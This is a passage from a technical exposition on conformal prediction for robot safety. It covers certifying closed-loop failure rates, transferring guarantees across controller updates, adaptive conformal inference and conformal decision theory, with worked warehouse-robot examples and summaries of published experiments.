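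The operator could also give the warehouse robot a short list of options. Suppose it only decides whether to go or wait at a junction, and the rule is to wait if anyone will come within 3 m. The robot goes if the whole prediction set lies beyond 3 m, waits if the whole set lies within 3 m, and otherwise asks a human supervisor. This program would agree with the reference if the supervisor answered instantly, but a person in a corridor, unlike toy food, keeps moving while the robot waits for an answer. To restore agreement, the reference program would have to pause for the same length of time, for example by pausing at every junction whether or not the robot has a question.

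The helper can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers faithfully, and they list this as a limitation. The proof can allow for errors by treating a wrong answer as another way for the two programs to separate. If the helper is wrong on at most a share η of questions, whatever happened before, the failure index is at most

α + η × (expected number of questions in a reference run).

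For a three-step task with questions on 58% of steps, a helper who gets 2% of answers wrong adds about 3.5 percentage points. If the helper makes more errors when tired or bored, η must cover the worst case. It is easier to fix the robot's controller and certify it together with the people who will help it.

### The whole loop or its components

Counting failures of the whole loop gives a tighter estimate of the failure rate than adding up prediction misses, because most misses do no harm. In Binny and Dixit's three-agent test, 40.4% of predictions missed, but only 2.33% of runs had a collision. Their two-agent baseline had an invalid conformal guarantee, but it had no collisions in 200 test runs, so its collision rate is at most 1.5% with 95% confidence.

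Certification also needs fewer assumptions, because it counts failures in the certification runs whatever their cause, including a stuck planner, a bug in the code, or detector errors that depend on the predictor's errors. It still assumes that the starts are independent, that deployment conditions match the test conditions, and that the operator recognises every failure.

The main disadvantage is that the certificate covers only one exact program in one set of conditions. The operator has to repeat the certification if the detector or speed limit changes, or if a new shelf narrows the corridor. The certificate also doesn't identify the cause of a failure, whereas component thresholds can show whether the detector or the predictor missed.

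Composing components does not avoid all of this work. In a closed loop, a new planner takes the robot to different places, so even an unchanged detector receives different images and needs recalibration.

Certifying very low failure rates is impractical. If each crossing takes a minute, certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes 5.7 years of continuous driving without any contact. The operator also can't run a real test in which failures injure people. Simulated runs are easy to repeat and harm no one, but the certificate then applies to the simulator, and extending it to the real corridor requires a separate bound on how far the two differ.

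Splitting the problem into components doesn't remove this limit, because a conformal threshold for a one-in-a-million miss also needs about a million examples. Splitting can make the examples cheaper, since labelling an image costs less than driving a run. Two safeguards that each fail in one run in a thousand would both fail in one run in a million if they failed independently, but in a closed loop one safeguard's failure can cause the other's. For rates that low, part of the proof has to come from a deterministic argument, such as showing that a physical speed limiter makes any contact harmless.

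## Carry the guarantee across a change of policy

When the operator changes the warehouse robot's controller, the old certificate no longer applies. Certifying the new controller at the 5% level takes at least 59 runs, and no guarantee covers those runs. To cover them, the operator has to carry the old guarantee over to the new controller before running it. This requires knowing how often the new controller acts differently from the old one, how probable each action is under both controllers, or how strongly people react to a change in the robot's movements.

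### Add the distance between old and new runs

A bound on the total variation distance between old and new runs also limits how much the failure probability can change. If the distance is at most ε,

Pr[failure under the new controller] ≤ Pr[failure under the old controller] + ε.

A proof can add ε to the failure index. The same inequality holds for the event that some prediction set misses, if the threshold stays fixed.

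The operator can bound ε without knowing how people react. As in the earlier comparison with a reference program, two runs with the same start and the same random numbers are identical until the controllers first choose different actions. If the controllers choose differently with probability at most 0.001 at each step, whatever has happened before, the runs differ within 50 steps with probability at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. Adding this bound to a failure index of 0.05 nearly doubles it.

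This calculation doesn't account for how large the differences are. A controller that always drives 1 cm/s faster differs from the old one at every step, so the bound on ε is 1, although people would hardly notice the change.

The method is more useful for an update that rarely changes what the controller does, such as a fix for reflections in a glass door. The engineers can replay the recorded runs and check at each step whether the new controller would have acted differently. Suppose it would have acted differently in 12 of 1,000 runs, and another 20 runs contain a failure. Counting all 32 as failures gives an upper limit of about 4.3% on the new controller's failure rate, with 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the recordings contain everything the controller reads and the engineers finished the update before looking at the recordings.

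### Reweight old runs by their action probabilities

If the controller chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, the operator can use old runs even when the update changes behaviour at every step. The probability of a run is a product of three kinds of factors:

- the probability of the starting situation
- at each step, the probability that the controller chooses the recorded action
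- at each step, the probability that the world responds as it did.

The first and last are unknown, but they are the same under both controllers. When we divide the run's new probability by its old one, they cancel, and what remains is

w = (π_new(u₁) / π_old(u₁)) × … × (π_new(u_T) / π_old(u_T)),

where π(u_t) is the probability of the action at step t, given everything the controller has seen. A run that is twice as likely under the new controller counts twice. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the same cancellation for single decisions.

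In weighted conformal prediction, the threshold is the smallest q for which the calibration runs scoring at or below q have a total weight of at least

(1−α) × (w₁ + … + w_n + w_max).

Here w_max is the largest weight the new run could have. The operator has to allow for it because the threshold must be ready before the run starts. If all weights are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

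The weights multiply over the steps, so long runs can require many more calibration runs. Suppose the old controller passes people on the left with probability 0.5 at each step, and the new one does so with probability 0.55. Each step then has a weight of 1.1 if the robot passes on the left and 0.9 if it passes on the right. A run that stays on the left for all 50 steps has a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The calibration weights average 1, so a finite threshold for that run at α = 0.05 takes about 117 × 19, or 2,230, calibration runs instead of 19. For 100 steps, it takes about 260,000.

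Most of this penalty comes from runs that almost never happen. With the same two controllers, the average squared weight over 50 steps is only 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, so for estimating an average, 1,000 reweighted runs are about as informative as 600 fresh ones. The distance method does worse here, because even the exact total variation distance between the two sequences of choices is about 0.28, which would raise a failure index of 0.05 to 0.33.

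Reweighting fails if the new controller can take an action that the old one never took, because the ratio is then infinite. This rules out most changes to a deterministic planner. Reweighting also requires people to respond to the robot's actions as they did before. If warehouse staff hear that the new robot is more careful and start cutting in front of it, the factors for the world's response no longer cancel.

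### When the calibration data choose the policy

The weights above assume that the engineers chose the new controller without looking at the calibration data. If they trained it on the calibration data, the distribution of new inputs depends on those data. Prinster and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Fannjiang and co-authors with first describing this situation, called feedback covariate shift. That paper was about designing biological molecules, where a model learns from one batch of measurements and then proposes the next molecules to measure.

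A 2024 paper by Prinster and co-authors extended weighted conformal prediction to several rounds of such feedback, and in principle to any data distribution. The weight of data point i is the total probability of all orderings of the data in which i takes the new point's place at the end. Each ordering needs its own calculation because the learner would have trained on different data before each decision and so used different policies. Ten calibration points and one new point have 11!, or about 40 million, orderings.

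In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate all the past policies by a single mixture, so that computing time grows only linearly with the amount of data. They also estimate the largest weight from samples. Their theorem holds for the exact weights, so a proof that uses the approximation has to account for its error separately.

### Cap the ratio and calibrate the cap

The methods so far take the new controller as given and calculate what its guarantee is worth. Conformal policy control instead adjusts the controller until its estimated risk is acceptable. It starts from a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be at most α, and an optimised policy π₁, which may be unsafe. For a cap c, the deployed policy chooses action a in situation x with probability proportional to

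min( π₁(a|x), c · π₀(a|x) ).

A very small cap gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

For the robot, the decision could be a speed profile chosen once per run. This avoids multiplying 50 ratios, because only one random choice differs between the policies. In this invented example, the robot touches someone in 1% of slow runs, 5% of medium runs and 50% of fast runs:

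| Policy | Slow | Medium | Fast | Runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 70% | 28% | 2% | 3.1% |
| Cap of 0.89 | 43% | 53% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Cap of 2 | 31% | 63% | 6% | 6.6% |
| Optimised policy | 20% | 40% | 40% | 22.2% |

With a cap of 0.89, the robot chooses the medium speed almost twice as often as under the safe policy and still meets the 5% limit. The final ratio can exceed the cap because rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 raises them. With a cap of 2, for example, the fast profile is 3.1 times as likely as under the safe policy.

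The operator doesn't know the contact rates and has to choose the cap from recorded runs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take calibration data from the safe policy, and from any later policies already deployed, with a loss between 0 and B for each decision. For the robot, the loss is 1 if there was contact and 0 otherwise, so B = 1.
2. List candidate caps from smallest to largest.
3. For each cap, weight the calibration data by the ratio of new to old action probabilities. Add the largest weight that the new decision could have, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
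4. Compute the weighted average loss, assuming that the new decision has the worst possible loss, B.
5. Stop at the first cap for which this average exceeds α, and use the cap before it.

If no cap passes, the robot keeps the safe policy. To deploy the chosen policy, the robot can draw an action a from π₁ and accept it with probability min(1, c·π₀(a|x)/π₁(a|x)), drawing again after each rejection. The operator can therefore change α without retraining either policy.

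The order of the search matters because risk need not rise steadily with the cap. Suppose the estimate is too high at a cap of 1 but happens to look acceptable at 5. An algorithm that picked the largest acceptable cap would favour such lucky estimates. Stopping at the first violation limits this selection effect but doesn't remove it. The theorem therefore has an extra term:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B−α) · ε.

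Here ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, relative to its size, when one data point replaces another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069. A program-logic proof has to use 0.069 as the failure index and needs a justified bound on ε. Limiting the ratio makes the policy change smoothly with the cap, but doesn't by itself make ε small.

Like marginal coverage, the guarantee is an average over calibration data and new situations. It also assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same, and Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating if that distribution begins to shift.

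Tests of policy control covered three settings, one of them a comparison with standard conservative optimisation. In another, a learner chose records to add to its training set from three datasets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. It had to keep its rate of choosing off-limits records at or below 20%. It did so while its prediction error fell, in some cases lower than without the limit.

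In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of a molecular design problem. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. Policy control kept the violation rate near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the controlled model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. A separate experiment on medical question answering tested a related method for filtering false claims, without any change of policy.

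A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a failure wastes one evaluation. The record-selection and sequence experiments provide little evidence about tolerances as low as 5%, or about people who react to a robot over 50 steps.

### Widen the radius by the effect of the update

A robot that plans deterministically has no useful action probabilities, but the operator may know how strongly people react to its movements. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this knowledge to set an extra margin. They divide the robot's operation into episodes. In episode j, the planner uses radius r_j, the operator records runs, and conformal prediction gives a threshold q_j that is valid for the current plan. The next radius must cover q_j and any change the next plan causes in people's behaviour.

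Suppose the next plan changes the robot's control inputs by at most Δ at any step. Two sums limit the consequences:

- The robot's own path changes by at most A_T·Δ, where A_T = L_Xu × (1 + L_Xx + … + L_Xx^(T−1)).
- The people's paths change by at most β_T·Δ, where β_T = (L_Yx·A_T + L_Yu) × (1 + L_Yy + … + L_Yy^(T−1)).

Each L is a sensitivity limit for one step. For example, L_Yx limits how far a person's next position can move per metre of change in the robot's position. The constant β_T has nothing to do with the failure index β. Since the score is the largest distance between predicted and actual positions, it can rise by at most β_T·Δ. The new radius is therefore large enough if

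r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β_T·Δ.

The difficulty is that Δ depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius. One solution is to try different radii, run the planner for each and keep the smallest that satisfies the inequality. The other assumes that the planner's inputs change by at most L_U per metre of change in the radius. Writing κ = β_T·L_U, the condition becomes

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ·|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

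If q_j is at most r_j, the radius can shrink, so |r_{j+1} − r_j| = r_j − r_{j+1}. Solving for the smallest radius gives

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ·r_j) / (1 + κ).

If q_j is larger than r_j, the radius has to grow, and the same calculation gives

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κ·r_j) / (1 − κ),

which requires κ to be below 1.

In the earlier corridor example, a planner with radius q needed 0.40 + 0.5q metres, and every recalibrated radius was too small. With κ = 0.5, the formula for a growing radius gives 0.40/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80 m after one episode, exactly what the new controller needs. The runs with no margin still lack a guarantee, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the initial radius is safe.

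The formula for a shrinking radius protects against the opposite reaction, in which people move more abruptly the closer the robot comes. Suppose a planner with radius q needs a radius of 1.20 − 0.5q metres. The operator starts with a safe radius of 2 m, and in the recordings 0.20 m would have been enough. Switching to 0.20 m would be unsafe, because a planner with that radius needs 1.10 m. The formula gives (0.20 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 0.80 m, which is again exactly the radius needed.

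### The two simulations

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. The target was 90% coverage over 50 steps, with 1,000 runs per episode. Tube coverage is the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the radius of the predicted path at every step. With the sensitivity margin, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and tube coverage met the target.

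Recalibrating after each episode without the margin made tube coverage drop to near zero in the early episodes, but coverage recovered once the radius settled. Calibrating only once also left tube coverage near zero, with a radius of about 0.54. These figures count prediction misses, not collisions, and a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region by stepping away from the car can be safer as a result.

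The quadcopter study gives numbers for checking the formula. It used r₀ = 8 m and κ = 0.6, and the first threshold was about 1.31 m. The next radius should be

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m,

which matches the reported value. By episode 5 the radius was about 1.02 m. Each radius is a weighted average of the previous radius and the latest threshold, so at least one later threshold must have been below 1.02 m.

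However, the study doesn't show that the margin is necessary, because all four methods avoided every collision, including the one that recalibrated without a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions alongside agents with the same policy, so changing one quadcopter's margin hardly altered their behaviour.

### What the sensitivity constant costs

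The sums in β_T can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If a small shift in a person's position can grow by 10% at each step, L_Yy is 1.1 and the corresponding sum over 50 steps is 1,164, compared with 50 if shifts don't grow.

Applying the formula to the equations of the car-and-pedestrian simulation gives a β_T of about 190, as long as the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 apart. The car's velocity commands can be as large as 5, but changing one by just 0.01 would add 1.9 to a radius that ends up at 0.78. To keep κ below 1, the planner's commands could change by only about 0.005 per unit of radius.

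Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is too conservative even for fairly short runs, and suggest estimating the constants from data instead. The estimate compares people's paths under different radii, but β_T concerns paths with the same random influences. A simulator can repeat a crossing with identical random numbers, but we can't repeat a real pedestrian's crossing with the same intentions. An estimated constant may also be too small, and the proof has to add the probability of this, δ_β, to the failure probability.

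The theorem proves that the radius settles near its ideal value if κ is below 1/3, but the quadcopter study used κ = 0.6. This doesn't make the radii unsafe, because the guarantee for each episode doesn't depend on convergence. Ignoring sampling error, each update multiplies the proof's bound on the distance to the ideal radius by 2κ/(1−κ) if the radius grows and by 2κ/(1+κ) if it shrinks. For κ = 0.6 these factors are 3 and 0.75, so a radius that only shrinks can still converge.

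The failure probabilities of calibration add up over episodes. With δ = 0.05 per episode, the union bound gives no confidence that the radii were valid in all twenty episodes. Using δ = 0.0025 per episode restores 95% confidence, but it raises the Hoeffding correction for 1,000 runs from 0.039 to 0.055, which exceeds a total allowance of α = 0.05. An operator who fixes the number of episodes in advance and needs a guarantee only for the last controller counts δ once, because each threshold comes from fresh runs. If the operator instead stops when the results look good, the failure probabilities must be summed again.

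Collecting the recordings is also risky, because the guarantee allows an average of 100 safety violations per episode when α = 0.1 and each episode has 1,000 runs.

Finally, the theorem assumes an open-loop plan, which the robot computes before the run. The warehouse robot chooses its actions from camera images, so a change in people's positions changes its inputs. The sums in β_T leave out this feedback, and including it would need another derivation.

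### Recalibration that is valid only at convergence

Binny and Dixit also alternate between recording and recalibrating, and they smooth each update:

new radius = (1−γ) × old radius + γ × new threshold,

with γ between 0.8 and 0.9 in their experiments. When the radius shrinks, the update of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues is the same formula with γ = 1/(1+κ). The difference is that κ comes from a limit on people's reactions, whereas Binny and Dixit tune γ by hand.

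When the radius grows, smoothing sets it below the new threshold, while the sensitivity margin sets it above the threshold to allow for the reaction to the larger radius. Binny and Dixit start from a radius of zero, so their radii have to grow at first, and smoothing makes the early ones even smaller. Their coverage claim applies only to the radius at which the process settles.

In the three-agent test, 11.03% of predictions missed after four rounds of 250 runs. This was slightly above the 10% target but far below the 40.4% with a single calibration. Retraining the predictor in every round lowered the miss rate to 7.10% and eliminated collisions in the test runs. These rates are per prediction, although the thresholds came from the largest error in each run. The share of runs with at least one miss was probably higher.

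### Barrier and Lyapunov controllers

A controller can also cause a shift with no people involved, because its model of the machine may be more accurate in some states than in others. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the sensitivity method to this problem. A control barrier function (CBF) h is positive or zero exactly in the safe states. The controller chooses inputs that stop h from falling too fast as it approaches zero, so the system stays in the safe region. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) measures distance from a target state, and the controller chooses inputs that reduce it.

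Both conditions use a model of the dynamics. To allow for model error, the controller adds a margin r to the condition, and the score of each run is its largest model error. A margin computed from old runs may be too small, because adding it changes the inputs and therefore the states the system visits.

In their example, the true system is ẋ = −(1+x)u, and the safe states are those with x ≥ 0. The model is ẋ = u, which gets the direction of the control's effect wrong. Each calibration run starts with x between 0 and 1 and applies a constant input of −0.3 for two seconds. This raises x, so every calibration run is safe. At the 90% level, the calibrated margin is about 1.34. To satisfy its condition with this margin, the controller applies a large positive input, which the model predicts will raise x. The input actually lowers x, and every run becomes unsafe.

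A larger margin doesn't help. Near x = 0, the input is about r and the model error is about 2r, so the error always exceeds the margin. This system has a sensitivity κ of at least 2, so the requirement κ < 1 correctly rules it out.

For systems that meet the requirement, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the same update formulas and prove that each new controller is safe or stable with probability at least 1−α, with confidence 1−δ. The initial margin does not have to be safe. The theorem covers feedback, which the open-loop version does not, because the controllers respond to the current state. But the dynamics must be deterministic, with all randomness in the starting state, so the theorem suits problems such as an unknown payload or a worn wheel better than people moving through a corridor. Again, the sensitivity constant grows exponentially with the length of the run, and convergence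 requires κ below 1/3.

An alternative is a robust prediction set, whose coverage guarantee holds for every distribution within a stated range. It needs no recalculation after an update if that range includes the distributions produced by every controller the operator might use. The initial radius r₀ can define such a set, since Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing it large enough for any permitted controller. However, the robot then always keeps the distance required by the worst of these controllers.

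### Which method suits which update

| What the operator knows | Effect on the guarantee | Suitable update | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the controllers would act differently | Adds ε to the failure index | A fix for a rare situation | Small changes at every step use up the allowance |
| The probability of each action under both controllers | Weights the calibration runs | A changed random choice, preferably once per run | Ratios multiply over the steps |
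| Those probabilities, and a policy known to be safe | Limits the new policy and adds a stability term | An optimised policy that may be unsafe | A proof needs a bound on the stability term |
| How strongly the world reacts to a change in control | Adds metres to the radius | A small change in margin or speed | The sensitivity constant can grow exponentially |

The operator needs these methods mainly for the first runs after an update. Recordings from those runs come from the new controller, so they can support a new certificate without any assumption about the change. But a transferred guarantee that limits the failure probability to 5% per run still allows about three failures on average in the 59 runs that the smallest certificate requires.

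## Use online recalibration and know what it promises

Online recalibration doesn't require the operator to know anything about how the controller or the people will change, whereas carrying a guarantee over to a new controller does. The program adjusts its threshold during operation, depending on whether its latest prediction sets contained the truth. This puts a hard limit on the number of misses, however people react to the robot, but the limit is so loose that a run of 50 steps can contain 25 misses without exceeding it.

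### Count the misses from the level

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method, usually shortened to ACI. The program keeps a working level α_t, which replaces α in the calculation of the threshold. After each step it observes the truth, sets miss_t to 1 if the prediction set missed and to 0 otherwise, and updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

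Here α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set, and a correct set raises the level by 0.0005. One miss and nine correct sets leave the level unchanged. The program returns the full set of possible outcomes if the level falls below 0 and the empty set if it rises above 1.

Let M_t be the number of misses in the first t steps. Adding up the updates gives α_{t+1} = α₁ + γ(αt − M_t), so

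M_t = αt + (α₁ − α_{t+1})/γ.

This is an exact count. To turn it into a limit, we need to know how low the level can go. The full set cannot miss, so a miss requires a level of at least 0, and one miss lowers the level by less than γ. The level therefore never falls below −γ, and

M_t ≤ αt + (α₁ + γ)/γ.

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the last term is 21. The limit over 1,000 steps is therefore 121 misses, which is close to the target rate. Over 50 steps it is 26, more than half. That limit is only slightly pessimistic, because the update rule allows 25 misses in 50 steps (at each of the first 23 steps, at step 31 and at step 41).

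Gibbs and Candès state a two-sided version, which limits how far the miss rate can differ from α in either direction. For the same numbers, it allows up to 281 misses in 1,000 steps. A safety proof needs only an upper limit on the miss rate, so it should use the one-sided version.

### A loop invariant with failure index 0

In a proof, the program needs three variables: the step count t, the miss count m and the level a. The loop invariant is

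a = α₁ + γ(αt − m) and a ≥ −γ.

Every pass through the loop preserves it, so the union-bound logic gives

⊢_0 loop : t = 0, m = 0 and a = α₁ ⟹ m ≤ αt + (α₁ + γ)/γ.

The failure index is 0 because the argument involves no probabilities. Modelling the corridor as an external procedure was too weak to establish coverage, but it is enough here because the proof uses only the fact that each step either misses or doesn't. The proof still holds if people react to the robot or the operator replaces the controller halfway through.

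The invariant depends on how the engineer codes the update. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, keep the level between 0 and 1 in practice and replace the infinite set with a physical limit on how far an obstacle can move in one step. Using the physical limit is sound if the limit is correct, but overwriting a negative level with 0 is not. Suppose α and γ are both 0.1 and the level is 0. The full set cannot miss, so the level rises to 0.01. The next set misses, the level drops to −0.08, and the program resets it to 0. This cycle can repeat forever, with a miss every second step instead of every tenth. The program should therefore restrict the level only when it looks up the threshold, without changing the stored value.

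Capping the stored level from above, by contrast, is safe and useful. The limit of 26 misses applies to the first 50 steps. Later, the stored level may have drifted close to 1, and the same formula then gives a limit of 206 misses in 50 steps, which is useless. If the program never lets the stored level exceed 0.1, the limit of 26 holds for every stretch of 50 steps. However, after a period with few misses, the sets will be larger than they would be without the cap.

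### What the count leaves open

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that ignores the data and returns the largest set in a fraction 1−α of the steps and the smallest set in the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a cyclic version as a baseline and calls its predictions "practically useless". For α = 0.1, the cycle is nine full sets followed by one empty set. It misses exactly 100 times in 1,000 steps and 5 times in 50, so its guarantee is better than ACI's. But a robot that used it would stand still for nine steps and then drive without avoiding anything in the tenth.

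This predictor misses with certainty at every tenth step, so long-run coverage does not limit the miss probability of the next step. It also allows misses to fall on the steps that matter most. If people come close to the robot in 20 of 1,000 steps, the predictor can miss on all 20 and the guarantee still allows another 101 misses.

ACI can drift towards this pattern without anyone intending it. Forecasts are easy when the corridor is nearly empty, and 200 steps without a miss raise the level from 0.1 to 0.2. This shrinks the threshold, so the robot meets the next crowd with a smaller margin than it had before the quiet period.

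The operator requires a run without any contact, and a smaller α doesn't help with that. The count can rule out even one miss only if the level stays below 0 throughout the run, which makes every set the full set. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) makes the corresponding point about a single step, that on arbitrary data a predictor with a one-step guarantee essentially has to return the whole space.

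To say anything about single steps, Gibbs and Candès add assumptions. The environment moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, the score function stays fixed, and the process has run long enough to settle. The average squared gap between the miss rate at a step and α is then at most

L(1+γ)/γ × (average shift per step) + Lγ/2,

where L limits how fast the miss rate changes with the level, and the shift is the change in the level that would give exact coverage. With no shift at all, L = 1 and γ = 0.005, the bound still allows a typical gap of 0.05, half of the 10% target. The model also excludes the warehouse robot, because its environment evolves without regard to the prediction sets.

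Some of this instability comes from requiring the fraction of misses to stay very close to α. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, require the fraction after T steps to be within κ·T^(−β) of α on every data sequence, where κ is a constant. ACI with a fixed step size meets this requirement with β = 1. They measure error as the gap between coverage at each step and 1−α, summed over all steps, when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Split conformal prediction, recalibrated on all past data, has a total error of order √T. Gui and colleagues prove that an algorithm can match this rate and meet the requirement if β is at most 1/2, but that for larger β the total error must grow at least as fast as T^β.

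Even a perfect predictor's miss count fluctuates when it misses with probability exactly α at each step. For α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 9.5. An algorithm that has to keep the count closer to 100 than that must sometimes use a threshold it would otherwise reject. Gui and colleagues propose an algorithm that runs split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the count would otherwise break the constraint.

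### Adjust the action instead of the set

A prediction can miss without affecting the robot at all, for example when the person is at the far end of the corridor. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore drop the prediction sets and adjust how cautiously the robot acts. Their conformal controller has one dial, λ, and a higher value means more aggressive decisions. After each step the program observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates

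λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. The same summation as before gives the average loss over t steps in terms of the final λ. To limit it, the engineer has to show that the decisions are "eventually safe". This means that there is a value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The average loss over t steps is then at most

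ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Allowing K steps instead of one accounts for a robot that needs time to brake. For prediction sets, the condition holds automatically because the full set always contains the true outcome. For actions, the condition must be proved, and it can be false. For example, if people walk into a stationary robot often enough, no value of λ keeps the loss low.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on a crowded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos. The robot had to cross the scene while keeping an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person.

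| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| ACI | 0 | 27.2 s | Yes | 0.08 m | 5.20 m |
| ACI | 0.01 | 26.7 s | Yes | 0.80 m | 4.58 m |
| ACI | 0.1 | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.77 m |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m | 3.79 m |
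| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 s | No | 1.12 m | 3.99 m |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.60 m |
| Always very cautious | – | Never | No | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

The conformal controller was faster than ACI and, at the three larger step sizes, avoided collisions. But every planner in the table met the 2 m target, including the five that collided. The planner that ignored people even kept a larger average distance than any of the conformal controllers. The theorem concerns the last column, which here does not show whether a planner is safe. The test covers only one scene with a fixed start and goal, and the pedestrians come from a video, so they could not step aside. Lekeufack and colleagues report that pedestrians sometimes ran into the ACI robot when its sets had grown so large that it had to stand still.

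The guarantee suits the paper's second experiment much better. A simulated factory robot picks items from a conveyor belt, and the controller adjusts the belt's speed so that at most 5% of grasps fail. A failed grasp does the same harm whenever it happens, so the average failure rate is the right thing to control. Over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps, the controller kept that average within the target and did as well as a method given the best speed in advance.

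### Plan around adaptive sets

Dixit and colleagues keep the prediction sets and use ACI in a controller that replans at every step. The controller plans paths that stay outside the adaptive region around each forecast. A forecast three steps ahead can only be checked three steps later, so the program scores each forecast when its target time arrives. As with the earlier replanning controller, the theorem depends only on the one-step-ahead errors.

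They set out to keep the failure probability at or below δ at every time step. What they prove is that the failure probability averaged over T steps is at most

δ + (δ₀ + γ)/(Tγ),

where δ₀ is the initial level, and only if the planner finds a valid plan at every step. They allow the obstacles to react to the robot, which an earlier paper by several of the same researchers did not.

A simulated drone had to dodge a flying frisbee in 1,000 runs for each setting. The success rate is the share of runs with a feasible plan in which the drone avoided the frisbee.

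| Method | Feasible, δ = 0.025 | Success | Feasible, δ = 0.05 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal sets | 83.8% | 99.2% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Earlier robust method | 87.4% | 100% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Gaussian error model (Kalman filter) | 97.1% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% |

The adaptive planner passed closer to the frisbee, which Dixit and colleagues consider an advantage because it makes the drone less conservative. But the planner got stuck in nearly a fifth of the runs, far more often than with the Kalman filter. They attribute this to sudden changes in set size when γ is too large, and suggest a backup controller for those moments.

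Later work combines these ideas with other safety tools. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) adds control barrier functions to conformal controllers but still has to assume that sufficiently cautious decisions reduce the loss. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planning frameworks and describes conformal prediction as a basis for "provably safe motion planning".

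### When a limited number of misses is enough

Control researchers have objected to such claims. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write in their work on barrier and Lyapunov controllers that adaptive conformal prediction "generally fails to provide probabilistic control guarantees". Their own safety proof requires the model error to stay within the margin throughout the run, so a single miss invalidates it. Some statisticians are cautious too. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the online guarantee "weaker", and *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

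Advocates reply that the stronger requirement is often unnecessary. Lekeufack and colleagues think covering all outcomes at once is excessive for many decision systems, and they value a guarantee that holds under any change in the world, even an adversarial one. ACI has also done well on shifting data, including the volatility of all twelve stocks on which Gibbs and Candès tested it with a 90% coverage target. By contrast, a fixed level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

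The critics are right about contact with a person, because one miss at the wrong moment is enough to cause it. A bound on the number of misses becomes useful when a separate proof shows that the machine tolerates that many. Suppose a robot follows a row of shelves at a distance of 60 cm, each miss can bring it at most 2 cm closer, and correct predictions never do. After 50 steps there have been at most 26 misses, so the robot is still at least 8 cm from the shelves. Both parts of this proof have failure index 0. The proof about the machine has to allow for misses in any order, since the predictions can miss at every one of the first 23 steps.

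If the proof only requires a limit on misses, a simple counter works better than ACI. Once the program has counted k misses, it uses the full set for the rest of the run, so there can never be more than k. The engineer can choose k = 3 instead of accepting 26, and can use any thresholds until the kth miss. The counter is crude because the robot stops permanently after the third miss. ACI enlarges the sets gradually and shrinks them again, so the robot can keep working after conditions change. Both approaches require a safe action for the full set.

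An operator who wants both ACI's flexibility and a probability of contact can reset the level at the start of every run and certify the adaptive program as they would any other frozen controller.

### The truth has to arrive

The update depends on whether each set missed. For the motion predictor, the program can check this only a moment later, after the person has moved. Each step of delay can add one miss to the limit, because the program may issue another set that is too small before it detects the last miss.

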